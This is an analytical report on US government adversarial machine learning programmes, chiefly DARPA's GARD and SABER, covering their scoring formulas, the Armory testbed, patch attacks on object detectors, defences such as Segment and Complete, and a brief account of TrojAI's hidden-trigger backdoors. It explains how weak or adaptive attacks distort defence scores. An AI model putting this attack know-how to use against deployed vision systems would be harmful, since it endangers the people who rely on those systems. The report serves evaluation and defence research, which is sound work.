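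Results on CIFAR-10, a smaller-scale test than DARPA had in mind, show how ambitious the image goals were. An ordinary network classifies about 95% of unaltered images correctly, but 0% under attack at 8/255. DARPA suggested Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training as a baseline, and their network classifies 44% of the attacked images correctly. The best network of late 2026 reaches 75%, which gives a DFOM of 0.79 and a DIBD of 1.70, so it would still miss the phase 2 goal for DIBD. The phase 3 goal for DFOM would require just over 90% accuracy on attacked images, roughly what Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people.

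### How the scores can mislead

Both scores are ratios, so they become unstable when their denominators are small, which happens when an attack is weak. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 88%, the baseline defence raises it to 88.5%, and the new defence raises it to 90%. DFOM is then 1 and DIBD is 4, which would pass phase 3, although the new defence has restored only two percentage points, or two images in a test of 100.

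A weak baseline inflates DIBD even when the attack is strong. If $N$ is 90, $P$ is 10, $B$ is 11 and $M$ is 14, DIBD is again 4, but the defended classifier is still wrong 86% of the time. DFOM is only 0.05, which correctly indicates a weak defence.

In GARD's RESISC-45 scenario, the testbed team used JPEG compression as its baseline defence rather than adversarial training. The table gives Armory's figures, in per cent, for two attacks, one that adds the same perturbation to every image and one that adds a patch.

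| Attack | $N$ | $P$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 93 | 6 | 40 |
| Universal patch | 93 | 23 | 21 |

The phase 3 goal for DIBD would require an accuracy above 108% against the universal perturbation. Compression did slightly worse than no defence against the patch, so $B-P$ is negative. A good defence with an accuracy of 60% would therefore get a DIBD of −18.5, while a harmful one that lowered accuracy to 15% would get +4 and meet the phase 3 goal. In another scenario, which combined radar and optical images, accuracy was zero with and without the baseline defence, so the denominator was zero and DIBD was undefined.

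A more serious problem arises when the attack is strong against the undefended network but fails against the defended one, because the formula then gives a high score even if another attack would succeed. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack in their set and 0% under the second. With $N$ at 95 and $P$ at 0, its DFOM would be 0.94 under the first attack, almost enough for phase 3, and 0 under the second.

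Neither score includes the new defence's accuracy on unaltered images. If one defence reduced that accuracy from 90% to 62% and another left it at 90%, they would score the same as long as both were 60% accurate under attack.

DARPA anticipated some of these problems. It warned that a third quantity, $N-M$, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense", and it asked evaluators to weigh the scores against the computation required, energy use and the attacker's knowledge. It also wanted histograms showing how the scores varied across random samples of inputs. The goals had to be "in the 90th percentile" of those values, which could mean that nine in ten samples must reach the goal or that only one in ten must.

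The testbed may have used the two ratios less than the solicitation implied. Armory's *Measurement Overview* lists accuracy on unaltered and attacked inputs but not DFOM or DIBD, although anyone can calculate both from the accuracies.

### Published attacks only

DARPA decided that GARD would use only published attacks, including any that appeared during the programme. The government would choose a set at the start and revise it before each evaluation. The testbed team would add new attacks from the literature and adapt them to the scenarios, for example by turning an attack on image files into a physical one. Developing new attacks to advance a team's own research was out of scope.

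This made the results easier to compare, because every defence for a given task could face the same attacks under the same limits. Outsiders could also repeat the tests. But defence teams could find out in advance which attacks they would face, and DARPA had complained that existing defences worked only against particular attacks.

The rule also conflicted with the best advice of the time. In the month of the solicitation, Carlini and colleagues wrote that testing a defence only against non-adaptive attacks is "of very limited utility". Athalye and colleagues had argued that a strong defence must also withstand future attacks within its stated limits. Designers who followed this advice would try to invent an attack on their own defence, which the solicitation seemed to forbid.

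Athalye and colleagues also recommended scoring a defence on each image against the attack that does the most damage, but DARPA's goals applied to one attack at a time. If two attacks each fool a defence on a different 30% of images, the defence keeps 70% accuracy against either one but only 40% against an attacker who can choose between them. The combined attacks planned for phase 2 might have tested for this, but DARPA did not specify how to combine them.

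Later research gives some idea of how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that builds an attack for each defence from known components. The researchers compared it with AutoAttack, the standard fixed set, on 24 defences. For ten, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. For the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better. A fixed set may be adequate for most defences but badly overstate the robustness of a few, and evaluators cannot tell which from the scores alone.

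Yao and colleagues' results also suggest that the rule did not necessarily exclude adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues likewise used no new techniques when they broke thirteen defences. If "published attacks" includes new combinations of published methods, a tester could follow the rule and still design an attack for each defence.

Draper said that the new algorithms had to stop known attacks, while the theory was meant to deal with "the attack we haven't thought of yet". This division of labour partly answers the objection, but DARPA set numerical goals only for performance in tests. It judged the theory teams largely by their papers, and encouraged but did not require them to use the testbed. A defence could therefore meet every numerical goal without any theory showing that it would withstand an unknown attack.

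The testers soon went beyond the solicitation. Armory's scenario for overhead photographs, dated June 2020, states that "black-box, white-box, and adaptive attacks will be performed on defenses". This was about six months after the planned start of December 2019 and long before phase 3, when white-box attacks were due. Most of the scenarios from 2021 and early 2022 also include plans for adaptive attacks. A later edition of Armory's *Scenarios* still lists them for image classification and includes several custom versions of published patch attacks. Yet DARPA (2021) continued to describe the testbed as a way to test defences against "known attacks".

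The change created a new problem for DIBD. The testers measured the JPEG baseline for overhead photographs with attacks computed on the undefended network, so the attacks were not adapted to the compression. An adaptive attack would probably have lowered $B$. DIBD would therefore understate the improvement over the baseline of a new defence tested against adaptive attacks.

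## What GARD produced and what its tests measured

GARD had about 15 partners, Draper said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. Universities developed most of the defensive algorithms. IBM, MITRE (a non-profit that does research for the US government) and the contractor Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. Google Research wrote tutorials.

Intel announced in April 2020 that it and the Georgia Institute of Technology would lead one of the GARD teams in a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. In the first phase they planned to improve object detection in images and video using spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. Intel did not explain the method, but the idea is presumably that a real car stays in roughly the same place from one frame to the next and fits its surroundings, while a false detection caused by a patch may not.

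DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, lists four products that anyone can use: the Armory testbed, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the APRICOT photographs of printed patches, and a set of deliberately weak defences for practice. DARPA credits them jointly to Two Six, IBM, MITRE, Google Research and the University of Chicago, but does not say what Chicago contributed.

Two of the four, ART and APRICOT, are older than the programme. IBM started ART in 2018, according to VentureBeat, and the APRICOT photographs were taken in the summer of 2019, some months before GARD's planned start. Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD had taken IBM's toolbox and "made it better".

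### The toolbox and the practice defences

ART is a library of ready-made attacks and defences. IBM moved the project to the Linux Foundation in July 2020, and the foundation counts 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. They cover altered inputs, poisoned training data, model theft, and attempts to infer what data a model was trained on.

Draper saw ART as the tool for developers and Armory as the one for people testing finished systems. He hoped companies would build on ART's common interface, so that when researchers answered a new attack with a new defence, every company using the toolbox could install it at once.

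Google contributed what DARPA calls "test dummies", which are defences built on common ideas and already known to be broken. Learners attack each one and work out why it fails. DARPA included them because designers often believe a defence will work against many attacks, then discover that it fails after a slight change to one of them. The audits of 2018 and 2020 had found the same weakness in published defences.

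This kind of practice is probably easier than the real task. In tests by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, AI agents did far better on clean exercises than on original research code.

### One Armory test from start to finish

Two Six built Armory so that a tester could swap one attack or defence for another and repeat the experiment exactly. One of its published tests uses street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, with a depth reading for each pixel as well as its colour. The test runs roughly as follows:

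1. The tester writes a configuration file naming the images, the object detector, the attack and any defence. Here the attack gets 1,000 steps to compute a patch, and a setting of 3 metres appears to limit how far it may change the depth readings.
2. The command `armory run` starts a container, a packaged software environment with everything the test needs. Armory can fetch the models, images and test scripts from outside.
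3. The detector processes 20 unaltered images and scores a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90.
4. The attack computes its patches, and the detector's score on the altered images is 0.50.
5. With a simple defence in place, JPEG compression, the scores are 0.89 on unaltered images and 0.57 on attacked ones.
6. Armory saves the results in a folder and removes the container.

The attack lowered the score by 0.40, and the defence raised it by 0.07. The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM), the share of the lost score that a defence restores, was therefore about 0.18. DARPA's goal for the first phase was 0.3.

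Outdated libraries stop much research code from running. Containers address this by packaging a defence with the right libraries, which makes it much easier for outsiders to test the defence by attacking it.

### The baseline scores

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives scores for two patch attacks, Adversarial Patch and Robust DPatch. The only defence it names is JPEG compression, so the results don't measure the funded teams' best work. Each row below is based on 20 images, and the last column applies DARPA's formula to the mAP scores.

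| Scene and input | Attack | Unaltered | Attacked | Attacked, with defence | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, colour | Adversarial Patch | 0.79 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Street, colour | Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −1.14 |
| Street, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Street, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overhead, colour | Adversarial Patch | 0.65 | 0.05 | – | – |
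| Overhead, colour | Robust DPatch | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Overhead, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Overhead, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

The stronger attack did the most damage in the simulated overhead views, where it cut the score from 0.65 to 0.05. The share of real objects that the detector found and labelled correctly fell from 68% to 19%, and the number of false objects rose from about 3 per image to 56. In the street scenes with depth, the same attack reduced the share of real objects found and labelled correctly from 94% to 75%, but raised the number of false objects from one per image to more than 22. The false objects therefore probably account for much of the lower score in those scenes.

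In practice, a weak attack did make a defence look more effective than it was. In one row, JPEG compression has a DFOM of 0.89, which would exceed even the second phase's goal of 0.7, but the attack was Robust DPatch, which had lowered the score by only 0.09. Against the stronger attack on the same scenes, JPEG compression had a DFOM of 0.18.

The two blanks in the table are unfortunate because they fall where the attack did most harm to a detector that used colour alone. According to Armory, they are blank because its version of JPEG compression was not fully differentiable, so the attack had no complete gradient to follow. The stand-in gradient that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used in 2018 would probably have solved this problem.

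Differences of a few hundredths mean little on 20 images. In the overhead test with depth, compression seemed to raise the score on unaltered images from 0.66 to 0.70, even though there was no attack to undo and compression mainly removes detail. In the overhead colour test, the defence appeared to make matters worse, but the change was smaller, from 0.43 to 0.40. That fall may be chance, or it may be the ordinary effect of compression, which lowered the score on unaltered images in the same test from 0.65 to 0.59.

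In a separate test on 100 images, Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* measured how often a patch made the detector report the attacker's chosen object. One attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without the baseline defence. Another attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded 56% of the time without the defence and 61% with it.

Simulated scenes also leave out part of what happens to a printed patch. According to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), GARD's seventh evaluation added patches digitally to finished simulator pictures rather than placing them in the scene before rendering. The attacker could use any colours, since the patch took up only a small part of the picture. In the paper's own experiments, which rendered patches inside the simulator, nearby objects and the weather changed how the patches looked.

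### APRICOT's thousand photographs

The APRICOT dataset gave GARD 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019). Each patch was designed to make an object detector report something that was not there, such as an apple, a cat or a person. The 60 patches covered every combination of ten target objects, three detectors and two shapes.

The team at MITRE printed the patches ten inches across on matte card. Twenty volunteers each received three and photographed them with their phones in at least five public places, indoors and out, from whatever distances and angles they liked. The patch fills about 2% of a typical picture.

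Braunegg and colleagues also digitally pasted the same patches into ordinary photographs. The table shows how often, in per cent, a patch fooled the detector it was made for. "Any object" counts every false detection at the patch, whether or not it was the object the attacker wanted.

| Detector | Target object, pasted | Target object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
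|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

Patch size explains a good deal of the drop, so printing, light and camera angle can't account for all of it. The pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the image, and nearly all the photographed ones filled less than 10%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, those made for Faster R-CNN produced their target in 7% of pasted images and 15% of photographs. The rate for any false object still fell by about half, from 80% in pasted images to 41% in photographs. Pasted patches in this group were usually larger than photographed ones, so even this comparison doesn't fully control for size.

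Patches made for one detector seldom produced their target label when photographs of them were run through another detector. The rates were 5% or less, except that patches made for SSD succeeded on Faster R-CNN in 14% of photographs, more than twice their rate on SSD itself.

Braunegg and colleagues then tested whether software could at least detect the patches. They trained a detector on ordinary images with patches pasted in, teaching it to find both the patches and everyday objects. On the APRICOT photographs, its average precision for patches was 0.94. But a detector trained on squares and circles of random noise did just as well, which suggests that both had learned to spot bright, busy shapes. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker could probably avoid detection by giving a patch the colours and textures of a natural scene.

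### Segment and Complete

The warning applies to *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), a defence from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland whose paper acknowledges a GARD grant. The defence tries to find a patch, black it out and pass the rest of the picture to an unmodified detector.

A small network, the segmenter, first marks every pixel that it thinks belongs to a patch. Liu and colleagues trained it on 55,000 attacked images and then on patches computed to fool the segmenter itself. An attacker may still make it miss some pixels, so a further step completes the shape. Suppose the patch is a square of side $s$. The defence considers every possible $s \times s$ square in the image and blacks out each one that satisfies

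$$\frac{d(\hat{M}, M')}{s^2} \le \gamma.$$

Here $\hat{M}$ is the set of pixels the segmenter marked, $M'$ is the candidate square, $d$ counts the pixels on which they disagree, and γ is a tolerance. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels. If γ is 0.2 and the segmenter gets no more than 2,000 pixels wrong, the true square must be one of the candidates, so the defence will certainly cover all of it, though it will usually cover some pixels outside the patch too.

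The guarantee covers only the removal of the patch, and it fails if an attacker can push the segmenter's errors beyond the tolerance. Even with the patch removed, the detector may not find the right objects. When the patch's size is unknown, the defence tries several sizes and starts with a low tolerance, raising it until a square qualifies or the tolerance reaches a limit.

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 pictures of everyday scenes from the COCO collection, using a 100-by-100-pixel patch. The adaptive attacks in the last column were tailored to each defence.

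| Defence | Unaltered mAP | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Adversarial training | 0.402 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| JPEG compression | 0.456 | 0.372 | 0.180 |
| LGS (smooths abrupt changes) | 0.427 | 0.352 | 0.159 |
| Segment and Complete | 0.490 | 0.450 | 0.440 |

JPEG compression helps against attackers who don't account for it, but nearly all the benefit disappears when they do. Segment and Complete loses very little under such adaptive attacks. Much of its strength comes from training the segmenter against attacks on itself. Under adaptive attack, the method scored 0.187 without this training or shape completion, 0.405 with the training alone, and 0.440 with both.

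This is a strong result on DARPA's scales. The defence restored 0.296 of the 0.346 that the attack had taken away, a DFOM of 0.86. DARPA's other score, improvement over a baseline, is about 7 when the baseline is adversarial training. Both figures beat the second phase's goals (0.7 and 2). The improvement score also beats the third phase's goal of 3, but the DFOM falls short of that phase's 0.95. However, the designers ran these tests themselves and chose the pictures and attacks.

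They also tried the defence on APRICOT, and it cut the success rate of targeted patches from 7.97% to 2.17%. These rates are rough estimates, since the test used only 138 photographs and the number of successful patches fell from 11 to 3. The segmenter had been trained on the other APRICOT photographs, which showed different patches made by the same method.

Segment and Complete did much worse in later tests. In *PAD*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on three types of patch pasted into pictures of pedestrians. They counted a patch as found if the defence covered at least half of it.

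| Sort of patch | Share found by Segment and Complete (%) |
|---|---|
| Noise-like | 100 |
| Made for printing | 34 to 38 |
| Natural-looking, five of six designs | 0 to 1.3 |
| Natural-looking, the sixth design | 29.7 |

Against one of the natural-looking patches, Faster R-CNN scored 0.743 without the defence and 0.740 with it. That is a DFOM of about zero, compared with 0.86 in the original test. The earlier experiment was sound, but the segmenter had learned to recognise noisy patches, and the new ones looked natural.

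Jing and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so their findings call for some caution. But in a larger comparison in 2025, Zheng and colleagues also placed Segment and Complete well behind the leading defences and found it easy to bypass with an adaptive attack. Retraining doesn't seem to fully fix the problem either. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) retrained the segmenter on patches from the CARLA simulator. The retrained segmenter removed noisy patches perfectly in the examples shown but missed one that resembled camouflage, and the completed shapes hid so much of the scene that the detector had trouble with the rest.

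GARD also funded research that had little to do with patches. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) acknowledges a GARD agreement entitled "Provably Robust Deep Learning". Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a classifier's average loss on the cases it handles worst, such as the worst 10%. Lowering it makes the classifier less likely to do badly on difficult examples, but does not defend against an attacker who alters the image. The paper is therefore better evidence of how broadly DARPA funded theory than of progress against adversarial examples.

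### How the programme ended

DARPA planned to pass GARD's results to other parts of the Defense Department in fiscal 2024 and then close the programme. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD that year and nothing for fiscal 2025. Some of GARD's tools went to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to spread the use of AI across the armed forces.

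The $10 million is the request for one year, and Intel's "multimillion-dollar" describes one team's contract. Neither DARPA's programme page nor DefenseScoop's report gives GARD's total cost or the funded defences' scores against the numerical goals, and neither mentions a final report. No public record seems to show whether GARD met those goals. The baseline scores don't show it either, because they measure the defences that the funded teams were supposed to beat.

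Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, nevertheless said the programme had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks. Draper had been more guarded on the podcast, saying he did not think anyone could devise "one defense that will be perfect forever" and that no such defense had ever appeared in cyber defence.

A defence can be the best available and still fail later. Segment and Complete beat every other defence in its own comparison in 2021, but by 2024 it was missing almost every natural-looking patch of several designs. Buyers need to know how often a "state-of-the-art" defence fails, as well as how it ranks against others.

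Draper's answer to the problem was a shared toolbox that could get new defences to everyone quickly. That depends on someone keeping the software up to date, and the record on that is mixed. The Ecosyste.ms entry *armory-testbed* reproduces a notice that restricts the original Armory to GARD's researchers and directs everyone else to a successor, armory-library. It dates the last change to the original code to 19 January 2024.

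The successor does not seem to have caught on. In 2026 Depscope's automated listing, *armory-library*, showed version 24.6.1 with about three downloads a week and a recommendation to consider alternatives. Such counts are rough and miss anyone who copies the code directly, but three a week is very few for software meant to become a common testbed.

ART has found a clearer use at the Pentagon. IBM worked with the CDAO's programme for AI testing tools to build the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), which combines a selection of the toolbox's methods with guides and a simple application for people who write little code. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a page for a talk on the project, mentions drones and surveillance among the military uses IBM had in mind. HEART is for testing, so a military office can use it to measure how easily a patch fools a drone's detector, even if the office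 has no defence to install.

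## Other government programmes before and after GARD

GARD combined theory, defences and testing. Most of the other US programmes addressed one part of the problem, and the newest, SABER, funds work on attacks but not on defences.

The intelligence agencies were interested in the subject before GARD began. In December 2018, two months before DARPA's solicitation, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence paid for a workshop in Berkeley that included a session on getting past defences. However, *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems* (Casola and Ali, 2019) records that the office's speaker spoke mainly about faked video.

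### Networks that vote

Quantifying Ensemble Diversity for Robust Machine Learning (QED for RML) was a short 2019 DARPA project on ensembles, groups of networks that vote on each image. DARPA wrote that varied ensembles seemed to resist attack better but that practice had outpaced theory. It wanted a measure of diversity that could support a proof that attacks of a certain kind would not fool the ensemble.

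With three networks and two classes, an attacker has to turn two of the three votes. If a perturbation fooled each network independently with probability $q$, it would win the vote with probability

$$3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

Voting would lower the success rate of a perturbation that fools each network 20% of the time to 10.4%, but it would raise a 60% success rate to 64.8%.

However, networks trained on the same photographs don't fail independently. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust CIFAR-10 network with images crafted against a separately trained robust copy, the drop in accuracy was still more than 60% as large as in a direct attack.

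A white-box attacker can also target all the networks at once. Suppose that each network is nearly linear around the image, that the true class leads by $m$ in each, and that each gradient of that lead has length $G$. Fooling one network then takes an L2 perturbation of length $m/G$. If the gradients are at right angles to one another, fooling $s$ networks together takes

$$\sqrt{s}\,\frac{m}{G}.$$

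To fool a majority of three such networks, an attacker needs a perturbation only 41% longer than for a single network. With 99 networks, the perturbation has to be about seven times as long, but the defender has to run all 99 on every image. If three networks had gradients that pointed as far apart as possible, the perturbation would have to be twice as long as for one network. A useful measure of diversity therefore has to reflect how much the networks' worst perturbations overlap, and their disagreements on ordinary images may not show this.

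In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, including an ensemble trained to be diverse. DARPA lists QED for RML as complete but does not say whether anyone found the measure of diversity it wanted.

### Working out which tool made the attack

Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED) followed in 2020 and dealt with what an investigator can learn after an attack. According to DARPA's *RED*, the programme aimed to automatically identify the tools behind altered images, faked media and other deceptions, and to build databases of those tools.

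The idea is plausible for images because different attacks leave different traces. The fast gradient sign method changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, while PGD changes many by less than ε. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack makes changes of many sizes.

In 2023 Nicholson and Emanuele trained a network to recognise such traces. They used five attacks, four of them at four budgets each, which gave 17 combinations. Given only the perturbation, a ResNet-50 identified the right combination 99.4% of the time. An investigator usually has only the altered picture, so the researchers also used JPEG compression to estimate the perturbation from it. Accuracy was then about 85%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

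Every image in that test came from one of the 17 known combinations, so the result doesn't show what would happen with an unfamiliar attack. Identifying the method also seldom reveals who used it, since anyone can download the dozens of attacks in IBM's toolbox. DARPA claimed only that knowing the tools might help to identify an adversary.

### Hidden triggers

IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, began the TrojAI programme in 2019 to address a different attack, in which someone tampers with training so that a network responds to a hidden trigger. The network might, for example, read any stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit. NIST notes that such an attacker has to control both the training data and the later input, whereas an adversarial example works on a network that nobody has tampered with. TrojAI's researchers looked for signs of tampering in trained networks,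 but a network that passes this inspection can still be vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples.

### SABER and the case for field tests

DARPA first advertised Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) on 29 January 2025, in the contracting notice *Future Program* (2025). The programme is to build a red team, a group authorised to imitate an enemy, and use it to test AI-enabled ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

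According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, the programme is needed because the risks to battlefield AI systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers have shown that they can manipulate AI by controlling its input, and have since developed other attacks such as adversarial patches, data poisoning and model theft. But they have usually tested these attacks in simulation or in physical settings much more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operations. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that attackers in laboratory studies usually have complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings.

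Published sticker attacks mostly failed against commercial cars, so a laboratory success rate can greatly overstate the danger. But laboratory attackers tend to target only the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, points out that an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, sensors, data or communication links. An enemy who combined several of these might do more damage than the published figures suggest.

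SABER reverses several of GARD's rules:

| | GARD | SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Theory, defences and a testbed | A red team and its toolkit |
| Systems tested | Public models and data | Military ground vehicle and drone |
| Attacks | Published ones | New ones encouraged |
| Better defences | A central aim | Out of scope |
| Openness | Public tools | Secret clearance, review before publication |

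Bastian's (2025) slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describe plans for two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving off-road vehicle. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise includes four experiments, at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9.

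SABER's red team may use physical objects, altered inputs, computer intrusion or electronic interference, but the attack must cause the AI itself to make an error, so simply jamming a drone's radio would not count. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days, and the red team must consider effects on multiple sensors. This is a harder test than most published ones, because a pattern that misleads a camera may have no effect on a laser range-finder.

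DARPA also plans to vary how much the red team knows, from white-box access to very little. If other conditions stay the same, the experiments could show how much protection an army gets from keeping its models secret.

### How SABER scores its red team

Bastian's slides measure the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}.$$

$B$ is the vehicle's performance without an attack and $N$ is its performance under one. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack, rescaled so that they can be added to $P$, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 10 km/h under attack, $P$ is 0.5. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the goals for the next three are to raise $R$ above it by 10%, 20% and 40%.

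A team could meet those goals without doing any more damage. Suppose the weights are equal and the first attack has no effect, with $P$, $T$ and $C$ all at 1, so $R$ is also 1. If the team halves its time and cost, $R$ rises to 1.5, which beats the final goal, but the vehicle still drives at full speed. Evaluators would need to see the three components separately.

Another problem with the drone's score is that the slides define $N$ as the mission failure rate. If the drone completes 80% of its missions normally and 40% under attack, the ratio of the two success rates is 0.5, but the failure rate under attack divided by the normal success rate is 0.75. The second ratio rises as the attack does more damage, which would lower the red team's score. Bastian presumably meant $N$ to be the success rate under attack.

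The slides also use $1/R$ as a proxy for security risk. This seems backwards too, because $1/R$ falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging.

### Contracts and findings in 2026

In February 2026, BAE Systems won a SABER contract worth $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin won one worth $4.7 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total $12.6 million, slightly more than the Pentagon requested for GARD's final year.

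HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a procurement record, lists 51 bids and shows Lockheed Martin's contract running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. If SABER's 24 months began with that contract, the four months of preparation would have ended in May, the ground-vehicle exercise would have begun in June, and its third experiment would have been due around the end of November.

DARPA does not seem to have published any findings. This is weak evidence of how the tests have gone, because the exercises require a Secret clearance and the contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything.

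Britain's nearest equivalent is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million in initial funding. It brings together universities and intelligence and defence bodies. Because it covers AI security in general, its budget doesn't indicate how much is spent on image attacks.

### Standards and law

NIST has contributed a common vocabulary. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues published a first draft with MITRE, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), eight months after DARPA's GARD solicitation. NIST issued voluntary guidelines in January 2024 and finalised a revised edition in 2025.

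The 2025 edition sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It classifies adversarial examples as "evasion", meaning attacks on the input to a finished model. A buyer can use these terms to specify which attacks a supplier has to test, but the taxonomy does not set a pass mark.

In this edition, NIST also considers three kinds of defence resilient enough to be promising: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which tries to prove properties of a network's output. The first two reduce accuracy, and the third needs a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods that only try to detect adversarial examples, and later work found that detecting them is as hard as building a defence against them.

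On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answering questions. The draft uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where the earlier edition used "AI". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) has an author from Britain's AI Security Institute, and NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

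SABER still focuses on the older kind of model. According to its FAQ, language models are excluded, and bidders should expect small classification networks on board the drones. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming generative AI but was neglecting the classic machine learning built into battlefield systems. If he is right, the work on agents will not make SABER unnecessary.

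The European Union's AI Act goes further than guidelines by legally requiring high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 15, providers must, where appropriate, have measures to prevent, detect and respond to several named threats, including adversarial examples. The Act does not specify a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy, so much will depend on the accompanying technical standards.

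This duty has not started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, which would include a European counterpart of SABER's drone.

### Paying for tests instead of defences

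SABER "is not interested in defense", according to its FAQ. The red team will give feedback to the people who run the vehicles, but others are responsible for making those vehicles more robust. GARD had already moved some way towards testing, since its Armory testbed and the Pentagon's HEART toolkit both help people measure weaknesses.

A test can be useful even when no good defence exists. If the red team finds it can stop a vehicle in certain conditions, the army can avoid using the vehicle in those conditions, add another kind of sensor or have a person check its decisions. A successful attack is also firmer evidence than a defence's good score, because a better attack could later defeat the defence.

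Existing tools were not designed for red-teaming AI in operations, and Bastian told bidders in his slides that none was adequate. His illustrations came from Microsoft's Counterfit and the toolbox that GARD had improved, so he evidently thought neither was enough for use in the field.

The history of broken defences is a better reason to keep testing image classifiers than the proof NIST (2026) announced in June, which supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof uses the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to show that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt. NIST argues that this makes a "one and done" approach to security inadequate. But the proof is about prompts, and the existence of a successful attack doesn't mean that anyone can easily find it. The proof also doesn't undermine certified image defences, which guarantee only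 that perturbations below a stated size will fail.

A failed attack in testing proves very little about a system's security. A week's experiment may miss a flaw that a determined enemy would find in a year, and the result may no longer hold once the model is retrained. Bastian chose a ground vehicle and a drone because they differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement. He expects methods that work on both to apply to new systems, although two vehicles are a small sample.

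Secrecy adds to the problem because outsiders will not be able to check SABER's results. Armory's baseline scores are public, so anyone can see that a weak attack made JPEG compression look effective. Makers of civilian vehicles may also never learn of a fault that their vehicles share with military ones. DARPA has good reason not to publish working attacks on military vehicles, but it could release average success rates, or the effect of different levels of access, without describing the attacks.

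Someone has to pay to fix the faults that testing finds. The US government still funds some work on defences; for example, Bartoldson and colleagues did their 2024 study of adversarial training at a national laboratory. But SABER has no budget for repairs, and no publicly known successor to GARD has one either.
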